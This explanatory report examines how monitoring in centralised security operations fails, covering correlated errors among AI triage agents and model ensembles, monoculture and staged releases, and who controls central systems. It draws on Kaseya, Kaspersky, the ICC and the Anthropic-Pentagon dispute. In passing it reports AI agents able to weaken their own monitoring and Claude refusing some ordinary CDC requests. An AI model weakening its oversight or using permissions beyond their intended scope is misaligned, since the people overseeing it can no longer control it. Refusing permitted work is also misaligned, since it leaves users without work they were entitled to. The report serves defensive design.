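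Two monitors can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for every monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this explanation, which software engineers developed in the 1980s, to AI. Suppose 5% of attacks are hard, and each monitor misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still 3%. Even if the monitors err independently on each attack, both will miss about 0.85% of attacks, more than nine times the 0.09% in the table. If the monitors also learned from the same data, the same attacks may be hard for both, which raises the correlation further.

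### Why extra copies stop helping

Running the same model again can correct a random slip, such as a badly chosen search. It can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Let *s* be the share of attacks that no copy can recognise, and *r* the chance that a copy misses any other attack at random. With *n* copies:

share missed by all = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but *s* stays the same. With a 3% miss rate and a correlation of 0.3, *s* is about 0.92% and *r* is about 2.1%. Two copies then miss 0.96% of attacks, and three or ten miss just over 0.92%. In the example network, this error floor is about 67 missed attacks a year. If every miss comes from a blind spot, *s* is the full 3% and even a second copy catches no additional attacks.

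The results of ALERT-BENCH, the triage test described earlier, suggest that such blind spots are real. Its five agent designs used the same model and search tools. All five missed the same attack 26 times, compared with about nine times expected if their misses had been independent. A majority vote over three runs of one design did not help.

A similar floor applies when a system averages the scores of several models. If *n* scores have errors with the same variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

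(1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *n* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. Researchers often express the result as an effective number of votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), which is how many independent models would give an equally reliable average. This number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many models vote.

### Do different suppliers make different mistakes?

A second monitor from another company may share the first one's blind spots, though most of the evidence for this comes from tasks outside security. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. All nine models got the same 51 questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would have been expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the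 time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured overlap among ten AI judges on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured much more overlap among agents that all used the same model to answer forecasting questions.

| Group tested | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes | Most votes possible |
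|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with one model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten AI judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a mixed group is better than copies of one model and much worse than an independent group. People share errors too, and by the same calculation Kohli put human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

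Two higher estimates probably overstate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But forecasters share some error simply because they are predicting the same events. If three people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they all have the same error after the toss, even if they reasoned independently. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but that calculation counts all agreement between the models, including agreement on correct answers.

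Programs written by AI give more direct evidence of shared mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program to the same specification. Five coding tools with 23 models wrote the new programs, and 48 of these passed a first test. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

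Changing the tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs sometimes failed, 55% of those from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same tool. Voting among three programs was still worthwhile, although it can correct a mistake only when no more than one of them makes it. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

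The most discouraging result for buyers is that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike in simulated financial markets, and coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

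This is weak evidence that the supplier doesn't matter. The listed models came from four companies with two models each, so at most four of the 21 pairs could have shared a supplier. The pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they are not 21 separate tests. What remained after the adjustment may not have been error, since reacting to a price trend can be sensible. The link with capability is better supported, but Ross and colleagues leave open whether it holds outside their simulated market.

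Their other experiment may matter more to a SOC. The models' similarity helped when they received accurate information, because they all pushed the price towards its true value. But when they all read the same false commentary, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. A SOC's monitors often share information too. Two agents from different companies will both miss a login that their shared logs don't record. SentinelOne's customers likewise shared one faulty list of files in February 2026.

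Some evidence from security logs suggests that monitoring errors are not always shared. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on the activity records of individual computers. Only one of 75 false positives appeared with both data formats they tried. This suggests that some errors depend on how a monitor presents the data, which a SOC can vary with little effort. The comparison did not cover missed attacks, where shared errors would do the most harm.

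Models also rarely disagree when one answer dominates. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that combining models gave more correct answers on cases where they disagreed. In one dataset, however, the models disagreed on only 243 of 2,274 cases because they tended to give the more common answer, so combining them barely improved overall performance. In a SOC's queue, "harmless" is the right answer far more often than in that dataset.

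Using a different supplier for the second monitor probably gives a SOC some independence, but the SOC can't tell how much from the supplier's name. Ghanem points out that two companies may train on the same public data or build on the same base model, and recommends measuring how often two checks fail together. A SOC could do this with the planted attacks described earlier. If each monitor judged the same 1,000 planted attacks and missed 3%, the number missed by both should be about one if the monitors are independent, about ten if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, and 30 if their blind spots are identical. The SOC would have to repeat the test whenever either supplier changed its model.

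### The argument against monoculture

Security researchers warned against everyone using the same software long before language models existed. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to call this a "monoculture", in 1997. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known version of the argument in *CyberInsecurity*, when Windows made up 94% of operating systems sold to US consumers. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random faults, but only a variety of software protects against an attack that would otherwise work on all of them.

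*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that share one underlying model. The two Federal Reserve economists show mathematically that adding more of these agents cannot dilute the shared risk, and they treat a bad update as a shock that hits every agent at once. They recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper does not show how large the risk is.

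In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) raised three objections to the 2003 argument he had co-written. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and surrounding defences, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Second, variety requires more money and expertise. Third, two suppliers are hardly better than one, and a network that uses both is exposed to the flaws of each.

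The first objection is weaker for a centrally managed network, because central management removes many of those differences. If one console gives all 20,000 devices the same settings and updates, a fault that affects one device will probably affect most of them. The objection still holds across different organisations. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike crash affected fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and the rest escaped mainly because they did not run CrowdStrike's software.

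### The case for centralising

A central SOC can see attacks that no single office would notice. If an intruder tries one stolen password in each of 20 offices, each office records one failed login, which is too common to investigate. A team with everyone's logs sees 20 failed logins from the same address within minutes.

Central teams can also repair faults faster. Cloudflare restored service across its network by replacing one file. If 20 offices had to install a correction separately, the last would not be safe until its own staff had done so. This advantage depends on machines still being able to receive the correction, and many CrowdStrike customers' machines could not.

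The third advantage is that fewer systems are neglected. A small office may have nobody who knows how to configure a detector or check that its logs are arriving. Schneier argues that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less skilled people. Geer and colleagues were themselves most worried about computers whose owners knew little about security, and central management is one way to protect those computers.

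Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends partly on how much worse it is for everything to fail at once. In the earlier example of mistaken isolations, cutting off 20,000 devices separately would cost $10 million, but cutting them off together would cost $40 million because nobody could cover for anyone else. On those figures, a central system that can take every office offline would cost less than separate systems only if it did so less than a quarter as often as each local system fails. A skilled central team might well manage that for ordinary faults, but a year without an outage is little evidence about rare ones.

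### Staged releases

In a staged release, an update goes to a few machines first and reaches the rest only if those keep working. If the example network's first stage covered 1% of its devices, a faulty update would crash 200 of them instead of 20,000. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its detection rules after the July 2024 crash and gave customers more control over when they receive new rules.

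Cloudflare released its software in stages, but its configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. By May 2026, it was also releasing these changes in stages, with automatic checks and reversal. It says a repeat of the bot file error would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

Releasing a new detection rule in stages delays protection. Suppose the example network sends the rule to 1% of its devices, waits an hour, sends it to 10%, waits another hour and then sends it to the rest. This would leave 90% of the devices without the rule for two hours, while criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

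Cloudflare faced this conflict on 5 December 2025, when it rushed out a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The change stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that instant worldwide changes are useful but rarely necessary. Staged releases don't have to be slow, since one of the company's systems began more than 50 of them in a week. Cloudflare often releases changes to non-paying customers first, so they bear more of the risk.

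Staged releases catch crashes much more reliably than missed attacks. Suppose a new version of the triage agent misses 6% of attacks instead of 3%. The 200 devices in the first stage are attacked about once every five days, so the worse version would miss only one extra attack in about 167 days. The SOC would approve the update long before that. A SOC should therefore test a new model on recorded or planted attacks before releasing it, and also check that the first devices keep running.

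### Keeping the last working configuration

A system can also reject an update it can't read and continue with the previous version. Cloudflare now does this where possible. CrowdStrike's sensor now checks that the number of inputs matches the number a rule requires, which would have stopped the faulty rule from causing a crash. Reverting to the previous version takes little work because the old file already exists, but someone has to check that it still works with the current software.

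A system that rejects an update and keeps its old configuration won't recognise new attacks. An intruder who could corrupt the updates might use this safeguard to keep a network on old rules. The system should therefore alert a person when it rejects an update, and again if it is still using the old version some hours later. The safeguard also works only if the system recognises a bad update, and it would miss a correctly formatted file with a wrong instruction, such as one to quarantine a harmless program.

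If no earlier version works, the system has to fail open, letting activity through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking it. Failing open gives an intruder a reason to break the monitor, while failing closed lets a fault stop legitimate work. Cloudflare chooses between them case by case and now lets web traffic through if its bot filter fails. The example network could reasonably do the same with ordinary office traffic but block changes to administrator accounts until the monitor returns.

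### Local fallback

Local fallback means that each device or office can do some of the work without the central service. During Amazon's outage, virtual machines that customers had already started kept running, although nobody could reliably start new ones. Similarly, the example network's devices could keep a basic set of detection rules and still stop known malware when they cannot reach the central service.

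If the triage agent fails, the team of ten can investigate only 160 of the 10,020 daily alerts, or 1.6%, so the fallback has to include a simple way to choose which ones. Fixed rules could put alerts about administrator accounts and critical servers first. The analysts also need regular practice working without the agent, which takes time from other work.

Staff also need a way into their systems when normal access fails. In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept engineers out of tools they needed for the repair. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it in April 2026 with more than 200 staff. An intruder could also use backup access, so it needs its own strong protection and an alarm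 whenever someone uses it.

Automatic fallback can also make an outage worse, as it did when Amazon's failover removed working capacity. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which shares traffic between servers, can remove during failover. The limit works like the cap on isolations described earlier.

### A second supplier

A second supplier can protect against crashes or missed attacks, depending on where the organisation installs that supplier's product. Suppose each of two EDR products has a 1% chance a year of crashing every device it runs on, each misses 3% of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3.

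| Arrangement | Chance of a crash in a year | Devices a crash stops | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product on every device | 1% | 20,000 | 3% |
| Each product on half the devices | 2% | 10,000 | 3% |
| Both products on every device | 2% | 20,000 | 1% |

Splitting the devices between two products makes it very unlikely that everything stops at once, but each device still has only one monitor. Putting both products on every device reduces missed attacks but doubles the chance that everything stops at once. Either way, the organisation pays for a second product and needs staff who understand both.

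Installing the second monitor away from the devices avoids this trade-off. It would read copies of the logs and have no power to act, so it couldn't crash or isolate anything. It would still miss attacks that leave no trace in those logs. The main disadvantage is extra false positives, which *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also identifies as a drawback of combining intrusion detectors. In the audit example earlier, a second agent with AIDA's error rates flagged about 117 more alerts a day, far more than the analysts had time to check.

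The second monitor doesn't have to be a language model. Ghanem argues that rule-based tools give real independence for the faults they cover, because they have not learned from the same data, but that they miss everything outside their rules. Similarly, the decoy account suggested earlier catches only intruders who try it, but it produces few false positives and doesn't share the triage agent's blind spots.

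## Who controls a central security system

A security system that works exactly as designed can still harm the people connected to it if whoever controls it uses it to do so. This is the problem of concentration of control, in which a few people or organisations can observe, exclude or disable many others. Two imagined cases show how it differs from unreliability.

Suppose the example network has a monitor that never crashes, never misses an attack and never raises a false alarm. It carries out every order from the security director and accepts orders from nobody else. The director tells it to find every employee who has written to a labour inspector and disable their accounts, and it does so without missing anyone or locking out anyone else. A better detector or a spare server would not protect these employees, and a less reliable monitor might have missed a few of them.

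Now suppose that 20 offices each run their own SOC under their own managers, and no office can give orders to another. All 20 check files against the same free list of known malware, which one volunteer maintains. A typing error on the list makes every SOC quarantine the same harmless program on the same morning, though nobody wanted this or had authority over all 20 offices. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the same pattern in AI, where one widely adopted model can fail everyone who depends on it at once.

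A second list would protect the 20 offices but not the director's employees, who need someone with the authority to refuse the order. In practice the two problems overlap, because anyone who can deliberately change the volunteer's list has power over all 20 offices, although none of them agreed to it.

### Four powers

The operator of a central security system has four powers, and different people can hold them.

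**Observing** means reading the telemetry, which shows what the payroll clerk opens, and when and where the clerk works. The clerk cannot tell when somebody reads it.

**Excluding** means refusing someone a service, for example by locking the clerk's account or ending a customer's subscription. **Disabling** means stopping the equipment or software itself, for example when one command isolates all 20,000 devices. The people affected by either can at least see that it has happened.

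**Deciding what counts as a threat** guides how the other three powers are used. If someone adds an encrypted messaging app to the list of forbidden software, every device starts reporting the app's users and may block them, even though nobody has ordered action against any particular person. This power also includes deciding what to ignore, and a rule that excludes a folder from monitoring helps anyone who hides something there.

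### Who could hold them

| Holder | What it could do | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Update every customer's software, end the service, or change what the product detects | Contracts, reputation, and customers' ability to delay updates or leave |
| Employer | Search employees' activity or lock out a critic | Employment and privacy law, which varies by country |
| Government | Make a supplier hand over data or drop a customer, or forbid the supplier's products | Legislation and courts, often after the order has taken effect |
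| Insider | Use an administrator's access for private ends | Narrow permissions, logs and watchful colleagues |
| Intruder who captures the system | Give any order that the captured access allows | Technical barriers, since the intruder is already breaking the law |
| The AI agent itself | Use its permissions in ways nobody intended | Those permissions, action caps and a halt it cannot change |

Those who control a central security system can act through one another. A government can act through a supplier, and an intruder who takes over an operator gains that operator's powers. It can also be hard to tell who has which powers. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, that customers know their own use but may not know the weaknesses, and that no single organisation controls the whole chain.

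An AI agent belongs in the table even if it has no ambitions of its own. The OpenAI agents described earlier could weaken their own monitoring because their permissions allowed it. The threat of dismissal or prosecution restrains administrators but not agents, so an agent's limits have to be technical or apply to the people who run it.

### Kaseya, 2021: an intruder in command

On 2 July 2021, criminals using ransomware called REvil took over servers running VSA, a Kaseya product that IT service firms use to manage their clients' computers. A flaw let them send commands without a valid login. Control of the servers let them switch off parts of Microsoft Defender on the clients' computers, then disable those computers with ransomware disguised as an update from Kaseya.

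Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its own customers and up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served, or about 25 for each customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which had no contract with Kaseya, closed most of its roughly 800 shops because a company that looked after its tills used Kaseya's software.

Kaseya stressed that it had more than 35,000 customers and that the attackers had not altered its source code. Volunteer researchers in the Netherlands had reported the flaw in April, and Kaseya was still fixing it. The researchers praised Kaseya's cooperation, but former employees told Bloomberg that managers had neglected security warnings for years. Both accounts may be true. The attackers needed only one unrepaired flaw, because the product already had permission to run any program on every computer it managed.

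### Kaspersky: a supplier within a government's reach

In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the software nationwide. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The department argued that Russia could compel Kaspersky to hand over data, install malicious code or withhold updates. It did not have to show that the company had done any of these things.

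Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the political climate and theoretical concerns, and that the department had disregarded its offer to let outsiders verify its products. The company had already moved some data processing to Switzerland and let governments inspect its code.

Kaspersky acknowledges that in 2014 its antivirus software copied an archive containing secret US hacking tools from a home computer. It says the software correctly flagged the archive as malware and that the company then deleted the files. US newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's products to search for such secrets, but the company denies helping it do so. An antivirus program has to be able to copy suspicious files for analysis, so the copying is consistent with both accounts, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

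Kaspersky's departure from the American market showed how much control a supplier can have over its customers' computers. In September 2024, its software replaced itself with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program, on many American customers' computers. Kaspersky said it had told customers about the change and wanted to avoid a gap in their protection. Some customers said they had not expected it and mistook the new program for malware.

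### The International Criminal Court: exclusion by sanctions

In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, citing what he called illegitimate actions against the United States and Israel. The court condemned the order as an attack on its independence. US law bars US companies from serving a sanctioned person. In May, news outlets reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account.

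Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. It confirmed that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the official's disconnection, which left it unclear who made the final decision. When the United States sanctioned four more judges in June, Microsoft said their accounts stayed open. This suggests the company had some choice in how to respond to the same kind of order.

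Whoever made the decision, a government cut someone off from a service in another country without touching a computer there. The case concerned email, but Microsoft also sells Defender and the login service that many organisations rely on, so a similar order could affect a SOC. In October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government.

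### Anthropic and the Pentagon: influence through training

Kaspersky and Microsoft had access to their customers' systems. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises a harder question about control because Anthropic's influence came mainly from having trained the model.

The Pentagon had used versions of Claude made for national security work since March 2025. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense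 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

In a Pentagon memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that operations become uncertain when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

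Anthropic answered that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that Claude was not reliable enough for the two excluded uses. It also gave the court evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before use. The restrictions on the two excluded uses existed only in the contract. On this evidence, Anthropic also could not exclude users, but it kept some influence over what the next model would refuse to do.

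Two courts reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she also found the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if asked.

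On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Before the ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their fear that a defence system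 might "fail to engage".

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges note that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing Pentagon work, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed.

The majority identified a real power, because whoever trains a model partly decides what it will refuse, and the customer may learn of a refusal only when it happens. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Testing before deployment would probably catch refusals of common tasks like these, but it could miss one that occurs only in rare situations. The California court noted that the Pentagon's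 records contained no discussion of why its own tests would not be enough.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to ordinary security products. National Law Review warns that the ruling could cover any supplier that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. Nearly every EDR vendor pushes updates, often daily, so it has more ongoing control over its customers than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

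A rule that broad also gives the government a great deal of power over suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. The majority answered that the Pentagon need not keep a supplier it considers a danger. But the California court had agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and had objected to the penalties the Pentagon imposed beyond that.

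In the meantime, the courts limited the government unevenly. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to pause the other designation because it was reluctant to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,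 expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why AI may make the problem worse

People who abuse a large organisation's powers usually need helpers, any of whom may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. AI can do much of the helpers' work, which leaves fewer people who could resist or expose the abuse.

A director might want to know which employees have contacted a labour inspector. A simple search would find emails to the inspector's address, but finding people who were more careful means reading each person's messages and records together. If each of the 20,000 devices belongs to a different employee and reviewing each employee takes 30 minutes, the work takes 10,000 hours, or 125 working days for the team of ten. At one minute and $0.10 per employee, seven AI agents would finish in about two days for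 $2,000.

If each of ten analysts has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting the order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the director needs only one person to start the agents, that chance is 10%. Real analysts do not decide independently, since they might all keep quiet out of fear or all refuse once one speaks up. A refusal may not stop the order if the director can give the work to somebody else, but a single leak can be enough to expose it.

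Anthropic made a related argument to the Pentagon, that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Much American privacy law limits what the government may collect, but the labour of reading everything it collected used to limit surveillance too.

Of the four powers, AI adds most to observing and to deciding what counts as a threat. It can read what people had no time to read, and it can apply a vague instruction such as "find disloyal staff" to thousands of cases. It adds less to disabling machines, because a few people could already disable many of them, as the REvil group did in 2021 without any AI agent.

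Training can also make an AI agent refuse to spy on labour organisers, and the director can't threaten it with dismissal. But copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so 20 agents offer little more protection than one. The supplier also sets the limits on what the model will do, so relying on the model's refusals moves some power from the employer to the supplier, a shift the Pentagon objected to.

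### Complete records

Defenders of central systems can reply that machines leave better evidence than people do. Two managers can agree on an abuse in person without leaving a record, but a well-built system records every search an agent runs and every account it disables. An investigator could later find a director's order, when it was given and every employee it affected.

This reply is strong if someone independent reads the records. The national security version of Claude stores a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects military secrets, but it also means that Anthropic, the only party with an objection, could not have learned of a breach from the scores. They may still help the Pentagon's own inspectors.

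A complete log may also fail to show why someone acted. A search of the clerk's files looks the same in the log whether the analyst suspects a stolen password or wants to find out who complained. Requiring a case number for each search would help, because an inspector could then check whether the case existed and justified the search.

### Abuses and gaps under dispersed control

Splitting a central security operations center into 20 local ones replaces one powerful operator with 20 less powerful ones, each watched by fewer people. If any operator, central or local, has a 1% chance of abusing the position in a given year, the split raises the chance of at least one abuse from 1% to about 18%. If a local abuse affects 1,000 people and a central one affects 20,000, the expected number of people affected is 200 a year either way.

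The choice then depends on two things the calculation leaves out. One is whether abusing power over everyone does more than 20 times the harm of abusing power over one office. It probably does when the victims would otherwise protect each other, since employees in a neighbouring office can't raise the alarm if they are locked out too. The other is whether a central operator is easier to supervise. The chance of abuse may well be below 1% for one team with an outside auditor, and may be higher than 1% for a lone administrator in a small office.

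Dispersed control can also leave gaps in defence. REvil captured servers belonging to separate service firms, each of which ran its own copy of VSA. Control was formally spread across these firms, but they all used software with the same flaw. Kaseya also ran a hosted version for other customers, which it shut down centrally as a precaution. It reported no victims there, but it had to ask the separate firms to switch off their own servers. Many of the affected businesses had hired a service firm because they had no IT staff, so returning control to them would have left some with no defence at all.

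### Requiring two people to approve

Under two-party approval, an order takes effect only when two people authorise it. If each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and they decide independently, there is a 1% chance that both approve it. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the chance rises to 3.7% (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, using the earlier formula for two monitors). The correlation may be much higher if the director can dismiss both approvers, so at least one of them should report elsewhere, such as to the organisation's legal department.

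Where the system checks approvals matters as much as who gives them. REvil's commands bypassed the login on the VSA server, and could also have bypassed an approval screen on the same server. A safer design would have each device check two digital signatures made with keys that the server never holds, so that an intruder who captured the server could not produce a valid order.

Requiring two people to approve an action gives a fast intruder more time to spread. So the example network could let one person or agent isolate a single laptop, but require two approvals to isolate more than 20 devices, search many employees' records or change a detection rule across the network. Rule changes are the easiest of these to forget because they look like routine maintenance.

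### Keeping the log elsewhere

An outside body, such as an auditor or a regulator, can hold a copy of the log that the organisation cannot alter. This discourages employers and insiders, who have jobs and reputations to lose, from misusing the system, but it does little against a foreign criminal who expects the victims to notice anyway.

An outside body that holds a full copy of the log can see what employees do all day. To prevent this, it can hold only a hash of each entry, a short string computed from the entry's contents. If each hash also covers the one before it, altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash, so they no longer match the outside body's copy. The body can then detect tampering without reading the entries, and request them in full only when somebody complains. But hashes can't reveal an action that the system never logged, so devices should report the orders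 they receive separately from the console that sends them.

### A local right to refuse

A local right to refuse lets an office or a device reject some central orders. For example, a hospital department could keep a server online until one of its managers had spoken to the SOC. This protects against mistaken or abusive central orders, and against a supplier that replaces its product without asking.

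An intruder who has taken over a local office can use the office's right to refuse orders to keep the SOC out. A manager can also refuse out of stubbornness while an attack spreads to everyone else. A reasonable compromise is to let the SOC isolate ordinary laptops at once but give offices an hour to object to orders that affect critical servers or everyone in the building. An objection should go to someone who works for neither the office nor the SOC. If an intruder is spreading quickly, the SOC can cut the office's links to the rest of the network and leave the office's own machines running.

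### Separating those who watch from those who act

An organisation can let one team read telemetry and another carry out containment. The monitoring team cannot disable accounts, and the response team sees only the records attached to a case, so finding a critic and locking them out would take people from both teams. The same division works for AI agents if each has its own credentials, but it gives no protection if one administrator can instruct both.

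The separation protects people more from being excluded than from being watched, because the watchers can still read the clerk's records and pass them to someone outside. The separation also makes it easier for each team to blame the other. Reed and colleagues describe this problem in AI supply chains, where several companies shape a result and none has a full view of it. Each order should therefore name one person responsible for the whole case.

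### Being able to leave

A customer that can change supplier has more bargaining power when its current one ships a bad update, raises prices or imposes an unwanted restriction. To be able to switch, the organisation needs its logs and detection rules in a format another product can read, and staff who have practised the change. Using two suppliers at once, discussed earlier as a protection against shared faults, also makes it easier to leave either one.

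Even a customer determined to replace a supplier needs time to do it. The Pentagon said it had many other suppliers, yet it allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A supplier that cuts off a customer without notice leaves that customer exposed for months, so contracts should require a notice period, and devices should keep applying the last rules they received.

A notice period doesn't help when a government with authority over the supplier orders it to stop at once, and the customer can't overrule that order. The customer can choose a supplier in another country, as the International Criminal Court did with its office software, but that supplier is also subject to a government's orders. American agencies that removed Kaspersky's software avoided the Russian government's authority by relying on companies under US authority, but relying on those companies might not suit the International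 Criminal Court.
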